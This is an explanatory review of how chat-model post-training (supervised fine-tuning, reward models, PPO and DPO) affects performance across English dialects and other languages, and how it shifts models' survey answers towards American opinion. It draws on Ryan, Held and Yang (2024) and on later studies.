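# Unintended impacts of language model preference tuning on dialect and global representation

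## How are chat models tuned, and what did the 2024 study test?

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a language model that only predicts text. Its developers then train it further, on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of several answers is better, until it responds to requests instead of continuing them. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested open models before and after this further training to see how it affects users around the world. The training helped speakers of American English more than speakers of Indian or Nigerian English. It also moved the models' answers to opinion surveys towards those of Americans, relative to those of people in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Performance in languages other than English often improved, although the developers had mostly aimed at English.

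Michael Ryan and Diyi Yang worked at Stanford, and William Held was a doctoral student at Georgia Tech. According to Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024), they became curious about the tuning after comparing model outputs for American, Indian and Nigerian English and finding a large gap. They call the whole process "alignment", a word with much wider uses in AI safety. "Post-training" is a narrower name for every step that turns a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into an assistant.

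### From base model to assistant

OpenAI set the pattern for tuning chat models with InstructGPT, a tuned version of its GPT-3 model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's Jan Leike gave the example of asking a model to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. He said GPT-3, the base model, might respond with gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as if it were text on a random web page. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments.

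Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first stage of post-training. A person writes the answer the assistant should have given to the Moon request, and training raises the model's probability of producing that answer, word by word. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta stopped at 27,540 examples for its assistant Llama 2 Chat after finding that tens of thousands were enough. The model learns from these examples what an answer looks like, and presumably also picks up the writers' English.

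Preference tuning comes next. The SFT model produces several answers to the Moon request, between four and nine in OpenAI's case, and a contractor ranks them. A plain sentence about people who went to the Moon might come first, and a correct paragraph on orbital mechanics last. From many such rankings the developers train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score for how much people would like the answer. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the model puts the chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

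$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make these chances fit the rankings as closely as possible.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its SFT version, because the scores become unreliable on text unlike anything the judges saw. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts at this stage, none with human labels, so what counted as a good answer depended on the reward model, which had learned from the contractors' rankings. In the example Leike gave Axios, InstructGPT's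 eventual reply about the Moon was one simple sentence about people who went there, took pictures and sent them back.

A poorly trained reward model can do great damage to whatever learns from it, a weakness that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives as a reason to look for alternatives. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without one. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward function there is a formula for the best model under the penalty, and one can turn the formula round to read the reward off the model:

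$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the SFT version, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Write $s(y)$ for the first term, which measures how much more probable the answer has become since SFT. What remains is a quantity to minimize that needs nothing but pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

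$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big).$$

Someone still has to supply the pairs of responses, such as the plain sentence about the Moon and the paragraph on orbital mechanics, which go directly into this expression. Training raises the probability of the sentence and lowers that of the paragraph. It makes the largest adjustments for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a later open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, adds a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after SFT and DPO. In this stage, a program checks the model's answers, for example to maths problems. The models in the 2024 study predate *Tulu 3*.

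### Who writes, who judges, and which prompts

Ouyang and colleagues reported whose preferences InstructGPT had learned. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test, to write the examples and rank the answers. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but to save money OpenAI usually had only one of them judge each comparison, so most disagreements went unrecorded. The researchers wrote the instructions and decided edge cases in a chat room. Prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, and for most of the project the company admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. More than 96% of the data was in English. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledges that the result is "biased towards the cultural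 values of English-speaking people".

InstructGPT answered the frog request with a story in French, even though languages other than English made up a tiny part of its tuning data. It often replied in English to requests in other languages, however. Still, a skill a model learns in one language can carry over to others, so the makeup of the tuning data alone does not determine who benefits.

By late 2023, the makers of small open models were largely using a bigger model to judge answers. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started with 1.47 million dialogues generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and filtered them down to about 200,000 for SFT. For preference tuning, they took 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four different models. GPT-4 had scored every answer on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. They used the top-scoring answer as the preferred one and a random pick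 from the other three as the rejected one. People chose the prompts, the criteria and the judge, but no human judged any of the answers.

### Earlier surveys of model opinion

Two papers from 2023 had already examined whose opinions tuned models express. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. On their scale, where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 against very conservative Americans and 0.774 against liberal ones. The scores for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, were 0.661 and 0.721. The tuned model matched both groups less closely, and its score fell about twice as much for very conservative Americans as for liberal ones.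 All the respondents were American, so the results don't cover people in other countries.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the comparison to countries around the world. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, holds 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. For each question, they measured how closely the probabilities an Anthropic model gave to the answer options matched the shares of respondents in each country who chose those options. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

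That was one finished assistant, with no base model for comparison. A footnote reports that, to the authors' surprise, the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. This hints that the later stage may matter less than one would think, but it doesn't show what happens between the base model and the end of SFT.

Ryan and colleagues reused the global survey questions and put them to a model from every stage where one was available. They also tested whether an assistant works equally well for different people, which opinion surveys cannot measure.

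### Nine models and three kinds of test

The study covers nine models with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) each. All date from 2023 and are very small by the standards of late 2026, so their scores don't describe current models. Two are base models, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral v0.1 from the French company Mistral AI. Three are SFT versions, and four are finished assistants.

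| Assistant | Base model | SFT data | Preference data | Source of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Llama 2 | Meta's own, unpublished | Meta's own, unpublished | Humans |
| Tülu 2 DPO | Llama 2 | Mixture, including Flan, ShareGPT and Open Assistant | UltraFeedback | GPT-4 |
| Starling | Mistral v0.1 | Mixture, including ShareGPT, OpenOrca and Open Assistant | Nectar | GPT-4 |
| Zephyr | Mistral v0.1 | UltraChat | UltraFeedback | GPT-4 |

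ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations that users posted online. UltraChat contains the GPT-3.5 dialogues used to train Zephyr, and UltraFeedback contains answers scored by GPT-4. Ryan and colleagues report that Tülu 2 and Zephyr were tuned with DPO and the other two assistants with PPO.

For English dialects, the study used transcripts of a guessing game in which one player describes a secret word and the other tries to name it. The model reads the conversation up to just before the correct guess and has to supply the word. In an example from Stanford HAI, a Nigerian speaker described "chicken" as "what we use to eat our jollof rice", while American speakers described fast food that comes in strips.

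The 2024 study measured performance across languages with two tests in nine languages, including Arabic and Telugu. In one, the model extracts an answer from a passage. The other is multiple-choice reading comprehension.

For opinions, the 2024 study chose seven countries: the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. It kept the 245 questions in GlobalOpinionQA that people in all seven had answered. Its score, survey similarity, is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so 1 means identical answers. Durmus and colleagues had used the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence, so the two papers' scores are not on the same scale. The 2024 study also gave Starling's reward model 554 questions about countries, taken from Reddit, to see which countries it scored highly.

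### What the comparison can and cannot show

Most of the developers had released their intermediate versions, so comparing them can show the stage at which a gap opens. If the base Mistral model does equally well on three dialects and its SFT version does not, SFT introduced the difference. But Meta never released the SFT version of Llama 2 Chat, so for that model the comparison shows only the combined effect of all its tuning.

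Ryan and colleagues tested existing models without changing them, so their study can't isolate which ingredient of a tuning stage caused an effect. Tülu 2 and Zephyr come closest to a matched pair because they share a method and preference data, but they differ in base model and SFT data. Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2 share a base model and little else. To attribute an effect to ShareGPT, for example, researchers would have to train the same base model twice, with and without it. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave such experiments to later work. They also warn that their four tasks may miss failures that would appear on others.

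A base model's low score is also hard to interpret because the model may not be doing the task. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the paper behind Tülu 2, reports that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 12 on a standard set of school maths problems before SFT and 34 after it. Some of that gain may be new skill, but OpenAI describes tuning largely as a way to unlock abilities that the base model already had and that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. Equally low scores for three dialects are therefore weak evidence that a base model understands them equally well.

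The four assistants all came from Western developers. To test whether that mattered, the researchers added two models tuned by Chinese companies, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B and 01.AI's Yi-6B, and compared each base model with its chat version. This check is looser than the main comparison because Alibaba released no SFT version, and 01.AI used only SFT, so Yi offers no evidence about preference tuning. Qwen's results also revealed a weakness in the guessing-game test. Its chat version began explaining itself before naming the secret word and ran past the limit of ten tokens (pieces of words), which lowered its score. When the researchers raised the limit to 100 and used the model's own chat format, the chat version scored higher than the base model instead of lower.

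## Does tuning help speakers of some dialects and languages more than others?

The dialect result in the 2024 study is based on recordings of guessing games. For *MD3*, Eisenstein, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) paired speakers within India, Nigeria and the United States and had them play over video calls with the cameras off. The player describing the secret word had to avoid five related words.

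In one Nigerian game, the secret word was "science fiction", and the describer could not say "future", "imaginary", "advancements", "time" or "travel". The describer asked for the three classes that pupils choose between in SS1, a year of Nigerian secondary school. The guesser answered "Commercial, Science, Art", and the describer told them to remember the middle one. The describer then asked what you call a film that isn't real, and when the guesser said "fiction", told them to join the two words. In the 2024 study, a model reading this transcript has to join the two words itself. Its answer counts only if it contains the secret word and none of the forbidden ones. Ryan and colleagues left out games that the players had failed.

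Before tuning, the models were bad at this in every dialect. Llama 2 named about 5% of the words and Mistral about 8%. SFT raised Mistral's accuracy for everyone, but by quite different amounts:

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral to Zephyr's SFT version | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| Mistral to Starling's SFT version | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

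The widest gap between dialects in a tuned model was 17.1 points, compared with about one point before tuning. Preference tuning then changed little. It significantly improved Zephyr's scores only in American English. Starling's scores did not change significantly in any dialect, though they fell most in Nigerian English.

Most of the gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when the models learned to imitate example answers, before they were trained on rankings of answers. Human preferences may still have influenced this stage indirectly, since many of the examples came from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already tuned on human judgements. SFT also doesn't always favour American English. Yi, which had SFT but no preference tuning, gained 7.4 points in Indian English, 4.0 in American English and 2.4 in Nigerian English.

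### Did tuning create the gap?

Ryan and colleagues write that SFT "creates" the disparity. But their scores could also mean that the base model already understood American speakers better and played the game too poorly for the difference to appear. The prompt explained the rules but included no solved game as an example of how to answer, and the form of an answer can matter a good deal, as Qwen's trouble with the ten-token limit showed.

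A rough calculation, which is not from the study, shows that the base model scored too low for much of a gap to appear. After SFT, Zephyr's predecessor named roughly 37% of the words in American games and 23% in Indian ones. If the base model had understood the two groups in the same proportion but usually failed to give a usable answer, its 8% score in American English would correspond to about 5% in Indian English. A three-point difference is easy to miss in samples of this size. MD3 has 957 Nigerian games and 1,103 Indian ones, and those totals include picture games that the 2024 study didn't use. The reported base gap of about one point slightly favors the view that SFT added to the gap. Showing the base model several solved games first would have been a better check.

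The games were also harder for some players than for others. American pairs solved 84% of their word games, Indian pairs 78% and Nigerian pairs 68%, and the Nigerians skipped nearly a quarter of their words, about twice the rate of the other groups. Eisenstein and colleagues had removed names they thought unlikely to be known everywhere, but they suspect the list still over-represents Western people and things. Dropping the failed games removes the worst cases, but the remaining games still mix dialect with culture. A model that can't connect jollof rice with chicken lacks knowledge of Nigerian food, which is a different problem from misreading Nigerian grammar. The sample was also narrow, since the Indian players were native Telugu speakers from Hyderabad and the Nigerians spoke Yoruba.

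Comparisons are better matched for African American English, because researchers have pairs of texts with the same meaning in that dialect and in standard American English. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle Yang (2026) ran such pairs through nine base models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The African American English versions were harder for all nine models to predict. On average, the models gave a token in those versions about 57% of the probability they gave a token in the standard versions. A base model can therefore treat dialects unequally before any post-training. However, text that is rare in the training data will always be harder to predict, so this difference alone doesn't prove poorer understanding.

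The tuned versions were about 3 points less accurate on reasoning problems in maths, algorithms, logic and planning when the problems were in African American English. Typing errors and translation into other languages lowered their accuracy by 0 to 1.2 points. GPT-5.5, a far stronger model than any in the 2024 study, also did worse on the dialect versions, so the problem is not limited to the small models of 2023.

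One possible cause of the accuracy gap was the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces before a model reads it. It may keep "building" whole but break "buildin'" into three pieces. Elle Yang removed that difference by making the models read character by character, and the gap widened in five models and narrowed in four. She concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage, but because she trained no models, she couldn't measure how much each stage adds.

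### Replying in a dialect

Understanding a dialect and writing in it are separate abilities, and *DiaLLM* (2026) measures both. It tests understanding with sarcasm and sentiment tasks in British, Indian and Australian English, and it uses a classifier to identify which variety the model's own replies are in. The guessing game tests only understanding, so a model could guess every Nigerian speaker's word correctly and still reply to everyone in American English.

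Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, studied models' replies. They wrote 287 everyday requests, put each into standard American English and six other varieties, and tested ten families of open models, including Zephyr and the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2, at every available post-training stage. Their main score compares replies to a dialect request with replies to the same request in standard English. It is 1 if the replies differ as much as the requests and 0 if they don't differ at all.

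Post-training pushed nearly all scores towards 0. For British spelling, Zephyr's score fell from 0.19 in the base model to 0.13 after SFT and 0.07 after DPO. The drop at SFT is less certain than the drop at DPO because base-model scores depend a good deal on the prompt's framing. For African American English, the score was already about zero in the base model. A tuned model can still use the dialect when asked, though. When the researchers asked a tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, from the Allen Institute for AI, to reply in African American English, it used the dialect's features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with 1% without the request.

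If everyone gets standard English, it might seem that training treats everyone alike. Kou and colleagues checked by looking at what each training step made more probable. Take a user who writes about a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies". The researchers prepared two replies with the same content, one with "who keep dragging you" and one with "who keeps dragging you". For a request $x$ and a reply $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the effect of a training stage is

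$$u(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}.$$

With $d$ for the dialect version and $s$ for the standard one, their "matching bonus" is

$$\big[u(x_d,y_d)-u(x_d,y_s)\big]-\big[u(x_s,y_d)-u(x_s,y_s)\big].$$

The first bracket measures how far training favoured the dialect reply for a dialect speaker. Subtracting the second removes any preference for or against dialect text that applies to all users. A negative bonus means training moved the model away from matching this user in particular.

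In all ten model families, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, after adjustment for the length of the replies and how probable they already were. The average difference was about 2% in probability per token, which is small but adds up over a reply. SFT showed the same preference in the four families with reported SFT results, so the effect is not specific to preference tuning. The base models already matched high-prestige varieties more than stigmatized ones, and post-training lowered the level of matching but did not create that order.

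The ten-out-of-ten result needs some caution because Kou and colleagues added that test after registering their plans. Their registered analysis pointed the same way in nine families but gave a clear result in only two. Their prediction that the split in replies would grow during preference tuning also failed. In addition, they compared spelling with grammar and vocabulary, and a model may adopt "colour" more easily than a missing verb ending for reasons unrelated to prestige.

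Current chatbots are less uniform than the open models. Kou and colleagues tested five, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The chatbots scored almost zero for African American English but between 0.12 and 0.50 for Nigerian Pidgin, so post-training does not have to erase a low-status variety.

Changing the preference data can make a model use a dialect again, but the model may overuse it. Fewer than 1% of prompts in the preference data for OLMo 2 contained a detectable feature of African American English or Singlish. The researchers retrained a smaller OLMo 2 model with extra pairs that preferred a dialect reply to a standard one. This had no effect until such pairs made up a third of the data, and then the model also used dialect in replies to standard-English users. In one run, its Singlish replies had more than nine times the user's own rate of Singlish features. A more careful mixture,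 which also penalized exaggeration, avoided most of these problems in the small model but had little effect on Qwen3-8B. Users may not want a chatbot to use their dialect. In a study cited in *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

### Reward models and African American English

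Mire and colleagues tested the reward models that steer preference tuning. They used a set of rules to convert 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into African American English. They gave both versions to 17 reward models, some of which were DPO-tuned assistants whose probabilities can serve as scores. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in the converted text, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for twelve.

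When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, one reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied a PIN. It scored the answer with the PIN higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The reward models also scored standard English replies above dialect ones when the prompt was in African American English, which would teach an assistant to steer the conversation back to standard English.

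The preference for standard English mostly disappeared on text written by people. Six of the 17 models favoured standard English, nine favoured African American English and two favoured neither. Tülu 2 DPO, one of the assistants in the 2024 study, scored standard English about half a standard deviation higher on the converted text, and African American English higher by about as much on the human text. Both sets of text have limitations. The human texts were mostly tweets, which the models had to score without a prompt. The converted texts have the right format, but speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of such conversions at only 3 out of 5, so part of the four-point drop may be due to unnatural sentences rather than dialect.

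Elle Yang's results are just as mixed. She gave ten reward models the same problems and correct answers in both dialects. Eight scored the dialects significantly differently, but the direction depended on the task. Standard English scored higher on algorithm problems, and African American English scored higher on logic and planning. The differences were small. Single words found only in the African American English texts scored higher than those found only in the standard English texts. Small differences in varying directions would fit the 2024 finding that preference tuning barely changed the dialect scores.

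### American English as the default

British spelling does better than African American English in these comparisons, but worse than American spelling. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and counted them in training data. American forms were more common in all six collections of pretraining text they examined and in all 21 post-training datasets, where their share ranged from 65% to 90%. In the data for preference tuning, reward models and safety, the share was 81%.

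They then gave models pairs of sentences that had equal numbers of tokens and differed only in whether they used the British or American form. The British version was harder for all ten models to predict. In each of the five model families, the difference was larger in the post-trained model than in its base model. This is consistent with post-training strengthening the American default, though comparing finished models can't prove it.

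Models tend to write in American English by default. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, answered questions with no instruction about which English to use, and a classifier judged between 66% and 79% of each model's answers to be American. Asking for British English cut the American share of GPT-4o's answers from 79% to 45% on encyclopedic questions and from 77% to 35% on informal ones. The default also matters in India and Nigeria, where schools, courts and newspapers largely inherited British conventions. An assistant may interpret a user's question correctly there but reply in American spelling.

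### Reading and answering questions in nine languages

The 2024 study's results for other languages were more encouraging. Ryan and colleagues tested models in Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. One reading test, Belebele, asks the same 900 multiple-choice questions in every language and takes as the model's answer the letter from A to D to which it assigns the highest probability. In the other test, TyDiQA, the model sees one worked example and then copies its answer from a paragraph.

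On Belebele, tuning significantly improved performance in most languages and did not significantly reduce it in any. On TyDiQA, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. Bengali scores fell for all four assistants, by 12.7 points for Llama 2 Chat, 9.7 for Zephyr, 8.2 for Tülu and a negligible 0.8 for Starling.

Ryan and colleagues attribute the difference to the languages in the SFT data. Tülu's developers had meant to train on English, but language-detection software found that 13.1% of the text was in other languages, and most of that came from ShareGPT. UltraChat, the SFT data for Zephyr, was 99.9% English. Tülu's data had 23,293 passages in Korean and 9,137 in Russian, while UltraChat had 4 and 13. Bengali was scarce in both, with 71 passages in Tülu's mixture of about 1.3 million and none in UltraChat. Starling's SFT data also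 drew on ShareGPT, though its developers did not release the full set.

This account is plausible for TyDiQA, but it rests on few cases, and Tülu and Zephyr differ in much besides the languages they saw. The account also explains less of the Belebele result, where scores mostly rose even for assistants with almost no such data. This is probably because Belebele only requires a model to answer with a letter. A model can learn to pick an option from English examples and then do the same in Finnish, but for TyDiQA it has to produce the Finnish words. A model that switched to English, as InstructGPT often did, would lose marks on TyDiQA. The study doesn't break down the errors, so this explanation is a guess.

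The results for the two Chinese models fit the explanation based on tuning data fairly well. Yi's developers tuned it on almost entirely Chinese material. It did not improve significantly in any of the nine languages on Belebele, and its performance fell in a few languages on TyDiQA. Qwen improved on Belebele in nearly all nine languages, but not in Telugu. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Qwen's unpublished SFT data covered more languages.

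Tülu improved on Belebele in all nine languages, but it improved most in English, so the gains in other languages do not mean that the languages drew closer together. The guessing game showed the same pattern, with scores rising for every dialect and most for American English. Ryan and colleagues describe the dialect result as a disparity and the language result as a benefit, but both descriptions fit both results.

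## Does tuning move a model's opinions towards those of the United States?

Ryan and colleagues put 245 opinion survey questions, which have no right answers, to the models. One asks whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, unacceptable, not a moral issue, or depends on the situation. In the United States, 47% of respondents said it was not a moral issue and 16% called it unacceptable. In Jordan, 86% called it unacceptable. The prompt contains the question, its four lettered options, and the start of a reply that stops just before the letter. The researchers treat the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D at that point as its answer.

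If $P_i$ is the model's probability for option $i$, $Q_i$ is the share of a country's respondents who chose that option, and $M_i$ is the average of the two, survey similarity is

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

The score is 1 when the probabilities match the shares exactly, and 0 when the model puts all its probability on options that nobody in the country chose. The researchers averaged the scores over all the questions and compared each country's average with the American one. For Llama 2, the results were as follows:

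| How much closer the model is to Americans, in points (hundredths) | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| than to Jordanians | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| than to Chinese people | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| than to Nigerians | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The comparison with Germans and Australians did not change significantly. The other assistants showed similar trends. Before tuning, every model's opinions were closer to those of Nigerians than to those of Americans, and afterwards the reverse was true.

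These figures are differences, so the American lead could grow even if a model became less similar to both countries, as long as the Jordanian score fell further. Santurkar and colleagues saw something similar when a tuned model matched both liberals and conservatives less closely. A model can also be closest to Americans without giving typical American answers. When Durmus and colleagues asked Anthropic's assistant about sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, while about 31% of both Americans and Russians chose that answer.

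The results for the two models from Chinese companies do not suggest that the shift requires a Western developer. Tuning moved Yi further from Jordanian, Chinese and Nigerian opinion relative to American opinion, despite its Chinese tuning data. Qwen also tended to be closer to American opinion than to that of the other three countries, but tuning changed its position less. Yi had only SFT, so the shift can apparently occur without preference tuning.

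### A model with no opinions

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, offer a simpler explanation of why models seem to match some groups better than others. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a census questionnaire. All the models showed a substantial bias involving the option labelled A, and many of the smaller ones chose it almost regardless of its content. To cancel out this bias, the researchers asked each question with the options in different orders and averaged the results.

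The base models' averaged answers were close to an even split on every question. Americans also split almost evenly between male and female, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year.

The researchers then ran the same test on the surveys behind GlobalOpinionQA. Models tended to score highest with the countries whose people were most evenly divided, and every model's answers were closer to a perfectly even split than to any country's answers.

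The alcohol question shows how a model could seem American without having any opinion. The scores below, calculated from the published survey shares, are for four imaginary models that ignore what the question says:

| Imaginary model | Similarity to the United States | Similarity to Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Splits evenly between all four options | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Always picks A, "morally acceptable" | 0.54 | 0.10 |
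| Always picks B, "morally unacceptable" | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Always picks C, "not a moral issue" | 0.66 | 0.26 |

A model that splits its answers evenly scores 20 points higher with Americans than with Jordanians, simply because Jordanians mostly agree with one another. It also scores higher with Americans than a model that always gives the most common American answer. On this question it would score slightly higher still with China, at 0.92, because opinion there is more evenly divided. Always picking the same letter can produce a gap in either direction. A model that always picks A scores 44 points higher with the United States, and one that always picks B scores 58 points higher with Jordan.

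### Can this explain the shift?

The objection is a serious problem for anyone who infers that a model holds American opinions from the fact that it scores highest with Americans. It is less of a problem for Ryan and colleagues, whose main result is how scores changed after tuning. Jordanians were just as united about alcohol after Meta tuned Llama 2 as before, so their unity alone can't explain why the American lead grew. The base models' closeness to Nigerians also shows that the test doesn't automatically favour Americans.

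Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that tuned models' answers varied more from question to question than those of base models, though they were still usually more even than the census answers. Tuned models can also give very lopsided answers. When Durmus and colleagues asked Anthropic's assistant to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of respondents in the United States chose the economy.

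However, the American lead could grow without any change in opinion if Llama 2 favoured one answer letter and Llama 2 Chat another. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the bias towards option A was about equally strong in base and tuned models, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

One of their results makes it more likely. On polls of Americans, most models matched whichever groups were most evenly divided. Llama 2 70B Chat, a larger version of the assistant in the 2024 study, followed this pattern only after the researchers averaged over different answer orders. They suggest that answer-order effects could also explain the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans that earlier work had attributed to human feedback.

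Ryan and colleagues do not report shuffling the options, so some of the shift they found may have the same cause. Repeating the comparison between base and tuned models with shuffled options would test this with fairly little effort. For now, it seems reasonable to accept that tuning moved the survey scores in a consistent direction, but to be less sure that it changed the models' opinions.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) examines whether models simulate some countries badly because people there disagree more. It finds no consistent link between how divided a country is and how accurately models simulate it. This is evidence against internal disagreement as a general explanation for differences between countries, but simulating a country on request is a different task from answering a survey with no country named.

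### Results from newer models

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) followed a much larger model through post-training, from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B to the final version of Tulu 3. Each prompt described a real survey respondent, such as a 68-year-old Roman Catholic man from Australia with traditional views, and the model predicted that person's answer. Ziaei then compared the spread of the predictions within each country with the spread of the real answers.

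The base model's predictions were 1.22 times as spread out as the real answers. This ratio fell to 0.59 after SFT and was 0.64 after DPO. Accuracy stayed near 50% throughout. The base model showed no gap between Western and other countries in how much of the spread it preserved, but a gap appeared after SFT and remained after DPO.

Further training on survey data widened the gap. The resulting model kept 70% to 87% of the real spread for Western countries and 11% for Nigeria. The smaller Qwen 3.5 9B models showed only a small gap at every stage.

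In this experiment, the model treated Nigerians as if they nearly all thought alike. The experiment measures variety, so it doesn't show that the model gave them American opinions. As in the dialect results, the main change came with SFT.

Finished assistants, including those from Chinese companies, also lean towards American answers. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten American and ten Chinese models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. It used a 36-item questionnaire about moral values and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. All 20 models answered the moral questionnaire more like Americans than like Chinese people. Five models refused some of the World Values Survey questions, and the other 15 also answered those more like Americans.

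On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Asking in a respondent's language raised a model's similarity to that person by about 0.04, as did telling the model that it shared the respondent's nationality. Much of the gap came from a few questions. The models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

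Haslett and colleagues collected ratings rather than probabilities, and compared which items each model and each person rated relatively high or low. An even split between options can't explain these results, because a model that gave every item the same rating would have had no pattern to match a person's.

The choice of questionnaire still affects the comparison. On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, though the gap was much larger for every model.

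The researchers tested no base models, so they can only speculate about causes. They suggest English web text, training on the output of American models, and tuning for harmlessness. Tuning for harmlessness best fits the moral questionnaire results, because both the models and the Americans gave their highest ratings to statements about avoiding harm to others, while the Chinese respondents rated them about average.

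### How stable are a model's answers?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to place 12 models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by their residents' answers to ten survey questions. One axis runs from concern with survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed, and all ten, including four Chinese models, fell in the self-expressive half, which includes most Western countries.

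The exact positions were much less reliable. For each model and question, the researchers calculated

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}.$$

The researchers added the variation in a model's answers when they repeated a prompt to the variation when they reworded it, then divided the sum by the variation between models. This ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. Making the prompt friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries.

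These results cast more doubt on differences between models than on the Western tilt they share. If every model gave the same Western answer, the models would differ very little, and the ratio could be high even though the tilt was real. The 2024 study is still open to this doubt, because it compares tuned models with untuned ones and used a single wording for the survey questions. It is some reassurance that every assistant moved in the same direction relative to Nigeria, but the exact sizes of the shifts deserve little weight.

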